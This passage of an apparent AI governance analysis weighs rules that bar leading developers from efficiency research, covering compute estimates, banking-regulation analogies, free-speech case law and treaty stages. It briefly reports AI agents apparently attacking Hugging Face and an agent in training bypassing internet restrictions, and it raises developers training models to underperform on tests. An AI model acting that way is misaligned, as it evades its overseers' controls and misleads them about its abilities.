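The relative productivity *q* depends heavily on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If we treat the other two-thirds as compute, we can calculate how a researcher's productivity changes when she has fewer chips, but the result depends on how well people can make up for missing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an attempt to measure this in AI companies, but it was inconclusive, so the table gives three cases.

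| Chips per researcher after the move | People can't replace experiments | People partly replace them | People replace them easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of the old amount | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One-tenth | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| One-hundredth | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The middle column uses a formula common in economics, labour to the power of one-third times compute to the power of two-thirds. Under this formula, the example's *q* of 0.5 corresponds to a researcher who keeps about a third of her chips.

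A well-funded startup could do better than that. Suppose a covered developer gives each researcher 100 chips for experiments. Renting 100 chips for a year at $2.50 an hour costs about $2.2 million, so a startup with 50 researchers would need about $110 million a year to match it. Many neolabs could pay this. A university could not, so a researcher who went back to one might have one-hundredth of her old compute, and *q* would be close to the value in the bottom row.

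*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives a reason to expect somewhat higher numbers. Besides running smaller experiments, researchers who are short of compute might turn to methods that take less compute to develop and suit smaller training runs. These methods are the most useful to someone with a small, unmonitored cluster, so displaced researchers could make less progress overall and still do more to undermine a limit on cluster size.

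The other loss is internal code and data. A new company has to rebuild the software that runs experiments and buy or collect its own training data, without access to years of logs. Its founders' memories speed this up, and the handicap should fade within a year or two. If *q* were 0.2 in the first year and 0.8 afterwards, the tenfold fall in the simple model would take about 4.7 years with λ at 1, compared with 5.2 if *q* stayed at 0.5.

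### What happened when rules bound only banks

No country has tried this rule on AI companies, but financial regulators have often restricted banks and left other lenders free to do the same business. Two American cases show how the business moved.

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt. In March 2013 three federal agencies told banks to be more careful with such loans. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* applied to the institutions the agencies supervised, including their subsidiaries and affiliates. It noted that most community banks would be largely unaffected because they made few such loans. Investment funds and other lenders outside bank supervision could keep lending as before.

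Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had clarified it. The main clarification came in November 2014, 20 months after the guidance. Leveraged lending then moved towards nonbanks. The study did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending standards, but it did find that they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their growing business. Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks through these loans.

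The delay suggests that a vague prohibition on research may have little effect until the regulator explains it and starts to enforce it. The borrowing suggests that a covered developer barred from doing efficiency research might gain from financing those who could still do it, which is why the sample clause counts support from all covered developers together.

In December 2025 two of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew the leveraged lending guidance. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged lending guidance withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) reports that they called it overly restrictive and blamed it for a significant shift in market share from banks to nonbanks. Covered developers would make the same argument for repeal as soon as startups began to overtake them.

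There are better numbers for mortgages. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (2018), Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru studied why nonbanks, lenders that don't take deposits, nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015. They looked at four changes that made lending harder for banks, including higher capital requirements and stricter supervision. Some places were affected more than others, depending on which banks operated there. Banks reduced their lending most where the new burdens were heaviest, and nonbanks partly filled the gap. Using a model of the market, the economists attributed about 60% of the nonbanks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology.

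So the displaced fraction was well above zero but less than one. The 60% describes why nonbanks grew, not how much of the banks' lost business they took over, so it is not an estimate of *d*. It does show that other causes can account for a large part of such a shift. If startups' share of efficiency research rose after a rule, some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, since neolabs were growing before any rule.

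The analogy fails in several ways, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- A borrower turned away by a bank still wants the loan and will look for another lender. When a developer drops a research project, often nobody outside even knows that the project existed.
- A nonbank needs money, which one lender can supply about as well as another. A research team needs scarce people, chips and private code, so the work should lose more in the move.
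- One new lender's loan helps one borrower. One new training method helps everybody who reads the paper, so a little displaced research could replace a lot of lost work.
- The banking rules raised the cost of some lending, while the research rule would forbid a whole activity. Specialists would have a stronger reason to leave.

The shift in mortgages took eight years, but efficiency gains could weaken a ceiling tenfold in two years. Researchers would probably move faster than mortgages did, as Discovery Loop's quick start suggests. If they moved as slowly, most of the displacement would come too late to matter.

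### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted some of their own work while rivals carried on. By OpenAI's account, a group of its AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face in July. The company then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, as Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations.

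OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access. The company announced that it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

Rivals kept releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.6 two days later. DeepSeek released a test version of a new model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. These companies must have trained most of the models before the pauses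 began, so we can tell from the releases that competitors did not stop, but not whether they sped up. Meta had also delayed a model over safety concerns, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

These pauses applied to training rather than efficiency research. During the August pause, OpenAI's staff could still look for more efficient methods in small experiments. The September pause came closer to limiting research because it covered tool use by the company's best models, which its researchers rely on to write code and run experiments. Even so, agent work per researcher at OpenAI nearly doubled between its September and November reports.

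We also can't learn much about displacement from the pauses. They were voluntary and short, and researchers who expected to return to normal work within weeks had no reason to resign. Even a complete halt would have been hard to detect from outside. If five covered developers each supplied a fifth of the example's 0.7 share of research input, each would account for 14% of the total. Stopping all research at one of them for two weeks would set the field back about two days if λ is 1, and about one day if λ is 0.5.

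## Comparing and combining actor rules with topic rules

A legislature that worried about how much research an actor-based rule leaves free could choose a rule that binds everyone. It has three main alternatives:

- A list of banned topics forbids anyone to do research on named subjects, such as new optimisers.
- A test of measured capability gain forbids anyone to develop or share a method further once experiments show that it improves a model by more than a set amount at the same compute.
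- A ceiling on experiment size forbids anyone to run a single experiment above a set number of operations without approval, whatever the experiment is about.

| Rule | Who must be watched | What must be defined | What leaks | Who loses freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-based rule | Five to ten companies with a few thousand technical staff | The trigger, the reach and the restricted research | Work by universities, startups, foreign groups and departing staff | The companies, their staff and groups that depend on their money |
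| List of banned topics | Everyone able to do the research, including students and hobbyists | Each topic, clearly enough for a student to apply | Secret work, foreign work and gains from unlisted topics | Everyone who works on a listed topic |
| Test of measured gain | Everyone who tries out training methods | The benchmark, the starting point and the size of gain | Small gains, unmeasured gains and foreign work | Anyone who finds a much better method, even by accident |
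| Ceiling on experiment size | Owners and renters of AI chips | What counts as one experiment | All work below the ceiling, and foreign work | Groups that need large experiments, mostly companies |

The ceiling on experiment size requires the least scientific judgement, because inspectors only count operations. But efficiency research often uses too little compute to reach the ceiling. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have allowed all 36 innovations on Barnett's list. To block even half of them, the regulator would have to watch clusters that a small company or university department might own.

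The test of measured gain has the same faults as an effect test for covered developers. Nobody can apply it until the discovery exists, and it misses progress made in small steps. The average record in the nanoGPT speedrun saved only about 4%, so a ban on methods that halve the cost of training would have allowed nearly all of them.

A topic list would cover the university optimiser that an actor-based rule misses. But every researcher in the field would need to know whether the list covered their project, and the list would need constant revision as the field changed.

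### Freedom and fairness

The main attraction of the actor-based rule is that most people can ignore it. A doctoral student who finds a cheaper way to train a hospital's image classifier would need legal advice under a topic list, but under an actor-based rule she could publish the method and teach it to others. Her laboratory could still lose a covered developer's funding, but no official would review her work.

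Engineers at covered developers can fairly complain that they are barred from some experiments that university researchers may run and publish. One answer is that their employers have far more chips and so can turn a promising idea into a frontier model within months. That answer is good for methods whose benefits appear only at scale, which have mostly come from large companies, but poor for methods that work equally well on eight chips.

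Legislators might still accept this unequal treatment, because the burden falls on a few rich organisations that can hire lawyers and challenge decisions. A topic list applies the same rules to everyone, but a student with an unclear case is much less likely than a company to get a quick ruling.

### Whether a limit on research is a limit on speech

In the United States, these rules would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Efficiency research involves both running jobs on a thousand chips, which looks like conduct, and writing algorithms and explaining them to colleagues, which looks like speech. No court has ruled on a law quite like this one.

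Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply existing case law to AI. Both work at organisations concerned with AI risk and consider research restrictions sound policy, but they expect serious legal obstacles. They think courts would probably protect training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights, which instruct a machine and are not discussed one by one.

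The best-known case on code is *Bernstein*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s, when federal rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. He sued over the requirement that he get a licence to publish it. A district court agreed that the rules restricted his speech, and in 1999 so did a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states. The panel's ruling covered only source code, which programmers read, and not the machine instructions produced from it.

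*Bernstein* does not bind later courts, because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules. Two other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be speech, but they also considered what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of them upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The government could argue that a new optimiser is similar, because anyone who downloads it can immediately use it to get more from a training run.

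An actor-based rule has two advantages over a topic list. First, it leaves alone academic research, which Mark and Scher expect to have the strongest legal protection. They think protection for commercial research may be weaker. Second, it need not stop anyone from publishing. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which block speech before it happens. Mark and Scher think a scheme that classified AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A topic list that banned publication would probably face the same test.

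### Rules that single out speakers

An actor-based rule has a weakness that a topic list lacks, because it forbids some people to do what others may do. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011) concerned a Vermont law of this kind. Pharmacies sold records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Unless the doctor consented, Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records or releasing them for marketing, and drug companies from using them for marketing. Others could still use the records for purposes such as health care research.

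Vermont argued that it was regulating commercial conduct. The Court answered that creating and sharing information is speech, and that the law burdened speech based on its content and who was speaking. Vermont therefore had to show at least that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was designed to achieve that interest. Six justices voted to strike down the law, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article *Sorrell v. IMS Health*.

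A ban on efficiency research at five companies also depends on the subject and the speaker. Gaps in Vermont's law hurt the state's case, because a law meant to protect doctors' privacy let pharmacies share the records for almost any purpose except marketing. A covered developer such as OpenAI could similarly argue that cheaper training can't be too dangerous for it to study if a startup may study it and publish the results. Evidence that about half of past innovations came from groups the rule doesn't cover would help the developer in court.

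The government could defend a research rule better than Vermont defended its law in Sorrell v. IMS Health. Vermont wanted drug companies to persuade fewer doctors, and the Court held that fear of persuasion cannot justify a limit on speech. A research rule would aim to keep the compute needed for a dangerous model from falling, which has nothing to do with persuasion. The government could also point to evidence that one covered company, Google, accounted for most of the measured gains. But it would have to prove that the rule delays progress by a useful amount, and estimates of the delay range from months to years.

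### Whether a licence changes the answer

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) weakens one argument that supporters might make, that a company accepts limits on its research when it accepts a licence. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. Colorado replied that it was regulating professional treatment. Eight of the nine justices sided with Chiles and sent the case back to the lower courts for stricter review.

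The opinion holds that the First Amendment protects licensed professionals much as it protects everyone else, and notes that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications. A condition that bans a company from studying optimisers has little to do with whether the company is qualified to train models. The government also could not rely on the fact that most of the rule concerns chips. According to the passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (2026), a law on the content of speech does not escape close review "just because it mostly regulates non-expressive conduct". Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect more than conversion therapy laws.

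The Colorado law in *Chiles* let counsellors express one view and punished them for expressing another, which courts treat as the worst kind of speech restriction. An efficiency rule differs because it takes no side in a debate. But the opinion repeats that laws based on subject matter are presumptively unconstitutional, and a ban on "efficiency research" is based on subject matter.

The opinion also describes two ways a law may limit speech incidentally, by restricting speech closely tied to separate unlawful conduct or by restricting expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content. The second description fits a cap on research compute, which limits operations regardless of an experiment's subject. It also largely fits a method freeze that governs only what a developer runs on its chips and leaves staff free to write and publish. But the freeze depends on which algorithm the developer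 uses, so it is somewhat more open to a free-speech challenge than the cap.

A law can survive strict review. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even when the advice concerned peaceful activities. The Court gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security. A research rule would have a better chance of surviving if Congress had gathered detailed evidence of the danger before passing it.

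### Handicap or protection

Covered developers would also object that the rule punishes them for being ahead. Suppose their methods stop improving while methods elsewhere become three times as efficient each year. A rival that began with equally good methods and a third of their compute would match them after one year, and a rival with a ninth after two. Some of those rivals would be Chinese. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that any rules should take into account how large the American lead over authoritarian rivals is and what kinds of regulation might reduce it, but they say they are uncertain about both.

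The legislature could reduce the handicap on covered developers by letting them use published methods. They would then lose only the advantage of their own discoveries, but the rule would slow them less.

The opposite objection is that licences protect the companies that hold them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out. A regulator of frontier AI would probably depend on the leading developers for expertise, and might write rules that suited them. The research rule would add another barrier. A startup that spends $900 million a year and competes through cheaper training would have to stop its efficiency research as soon as its spending crossed the $1 billion trigger. It might stay below the trigger or move abroad, and the leaders would have one less challenger.

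Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high trigger reduces pressure for market concentration because small companies avoid compliance costs. That is true of a company spending $50 million, but a company close to the trigger still faces a sudden loss if it crosses it. The legislature could phase in the research limits, for example with a loose compute cap that starts at $500 million in spending and tightens as spending rises to $2 billion.

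The rules could both protect and handicap the leaders, who would keep their customers and chips but lose their research advantage. The handicap would probably be larger under a compute ceiling, because the leaders could no longer use their extra chips for bigger training runs and the quality of their methods would matter more. In American lending, the companies outside the stricter rules gained market share, which also suggests that the handicap would outweigh the protection.

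### A startup publishes a tenfold gain

The legislature might reduce some of these weaknesses by combining an actor-based rule with another measure. To test the combinations, suppose a startup with twenty employees and no money from covered developers publishes a training method, with code, that needs only a tenth of the usual operations. Such a discovery would be exceptional, because of the seven innovations in the study by Sanderson and colleagues, only the Transformer clearly produced a gain of more than tenfold.

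An actor-based rule alone would not prohibit what the startup did. If the compute ceiling is 10²⁵ operations, the government would have to lower it to 10²⁴ to restore its effect.

### Adding a short list of topics banned for everyone

The first combination keeps the actor-based rule for general efficiency research and bans everyone from researching a few especially harmful topics. The best candidate is distributed training, which spreads one training run across many small clusters so that none is large enough to need monitoring. Article VIII of the MIRI draft also restricts research on it.

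The legislature could introduce the combination in four steps:

1. It passes the actor-based rule.
2. It names two or three topics, such as distributed training across unmonitored clusters and ways to disguise training from chip monitors.
3. Federal agencies stop funding those topics and set up a confidential channel for people who discover such a method by accident.
4. If that is not enough, Congress bans private research on the listed topics, and finally publication.

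The funding step comes early because the government has wide discretion over what it pays for, so this step raises fewer constitutional problems. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest that domestic restrictions could begin with funding and publication, but a publication ban is the hardest part to defend. The closest precedent they cite is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the Act.

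A court would also ask whether the government had less restrictive options. Opponents of a research ban would cite the responses to distributed training that Barnett describes, including a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower cap on their size, and requests that internet providers look for suspicious traffic. The government could reply that Barnett expects lower size caps to make monitoring more intrusive, and that skilled adversaries might disguise their traffic.

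The startup's method is not on the list, because it makes all training more efficient and was not designed for evasion. The startup may therefore publish it, and the combined rule does no better in this case than the actor-based rule alone. Yet the method also helps people evade monitoring. With it, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations in about ten weeks instead of two years.

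If the legislature closed this gap by banning any method that makes small clusters more dangerous, the short list would become a ban on efficiency research for everyone, because every large efficiency gain has that effect. The list is useful only if it stays narrow, protecting the monitoring system and leaving general progress to other measures.

### Widening the rule as outsiders catch up

In the second combination, the rule starts with a few companies and covers more when models from outside approach the frontier. It could work as follows:

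1. The statute sets the usual spending trigger and a distance from the frontier, measured in points on a fixed set of capability tests.
2. Every three months, the regulator tests the best models from uncovered groups and from covered developers.
3. If an uncovered group's model comes within the set distance, its developer has ninety days to apply for a licence, and the research rule then applies to it.
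4. A developer that falls well behind again for a year can give up its licence.

The statute should not measure the distance in months. Once the leaders stop improving, a company that took twelve months to reach their level would always count as twelve months behind, even though its model is just as good. Measuring the distance in points on a test avoids this problem, although developers could train their models to do badly on the tests. The distance also has to be small at first, because the best open-weight models are so close to the frontier that a large one would cover their developers immediately.

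Slowing the leaders makes the rule more likely to widen. If outside groups start a year behind and continue at their old pace, they will come within six months' progress of the frontier after about six months. The rule would therefore cover more and more companies, and would gradually lose the small scope that made it easy to inspect.

Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, and that an agency would need clear authority from Congress. Congress should therefore put the formula in the statute, so the regulator can apply it without writing a new rule each time. Mark and Scher also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins, which would matter to a company told to stop its research in ninety days.

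The startup has published a method but trained no large model, so the rule does not widen to include it. A neolab with enough compute for 10²⁴ operations may then use the method to train a model that would otherwise have taken 10²⁵. If the model comes within the set distance, the neolab must stop its own efficiency research three months after the next round of tests. By then the startup's method is widely known, and the wider rule can only slow the neolab's later discoveries.

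The distance also gives little warning of a sudden jump. If progress is threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 25 months of progress, so a group that was far outside the distance could pass the leaders with one training run. A better design would also tie the compute ceiling to confirmed gains, so that the ceiling would fall automatically from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ once the regulator had verified the startup's claim. Verifying the claim at full scale would probably require a covered developer's chips, and that developer would have a reason to understate the gain, since a lower ceiling would limit its own models.

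### A first stage towards a wider agreement

The third combination treats the actor-based rule as temporary. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues includes a six-stage path to its treaty, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. Research limits take effect only in the fourth stage, so an actor-based rule could apply before then. The path includes no such rule, which makes the last column of the table an addition to their plan.

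| Stage | What the MIRI draft describes | What an actor-based rule could add |
|---|---|---|
| One | The United States and China declare limits on some uses of AI, promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips and research | Licences for the largest American developers, and records of their research |
| Two | They open secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance | Limits on efficiency research at those developers, and perhaps matching Chinese limits |
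| Three | They negotiate compute limits, chip monitoring and research restrictions, and test ways of checking chip use | Practical experience of inspecting research |
| Four | The treaty takes effect | Licences as one way to enforce a ban that now binds everyone |
| Five | Governments use the time to work on alignment and other problems | Continued enforcement |
| Six | The world develops superintelligence safely | Rules to suit the solutions found |

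Matching rules in both countries would be easier to negotiate than a ban on the whole field, because each government would have to inspect only a few companies. The yearly reports in the second stage exclude algorithms and model weights, so neither side would have to reveal its best methods at that stage. However, each government would inspect its own companies, and neither would have much reason to trust the other's results until they had agreed on a way to check them.

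Time is the main difficulty. The MIRI team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Limiting only efficiency research is less drastic than a pause, but these estimates suggest that the plan's first three stages, which have no dates, could not take very long.

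If the startup publishes its method during the second stage, which is lawful in the United States, Chinese developers can use it as easily as American ones. The negotiators in the third stage then have to lower their planned limits. The MIRI threshold for prohibited training would fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³, and the threshold for monitoring from 10²² to 10²¹. To keep small clusters as harmless as before, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from sixteen H100s to one or two, which would bring many university laboratories under monitoring.

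If the startup makes the discovery in the fourth stage, the treaty forbids it to publish, and it must report the method through its government's secure channel. Universities and startups that supported the actor-based rule because it spared them would then be under the wider ban, so legislators should tell them at the start that the exemption may end.

The treaty would not remove the constitutional problem in the United States. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices wrote that no international agreement can free the government from the Constitution's limits, and courts have generally accepted that principle since. If the startup published anyway and won in court, the treaty's technical body would have to respond by lowering the thresholds. Scher and colleagues expect that some progress may continue even under a ban, and propose that the technical body test newly trained models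 to decide when the thresholds need to be lowered.
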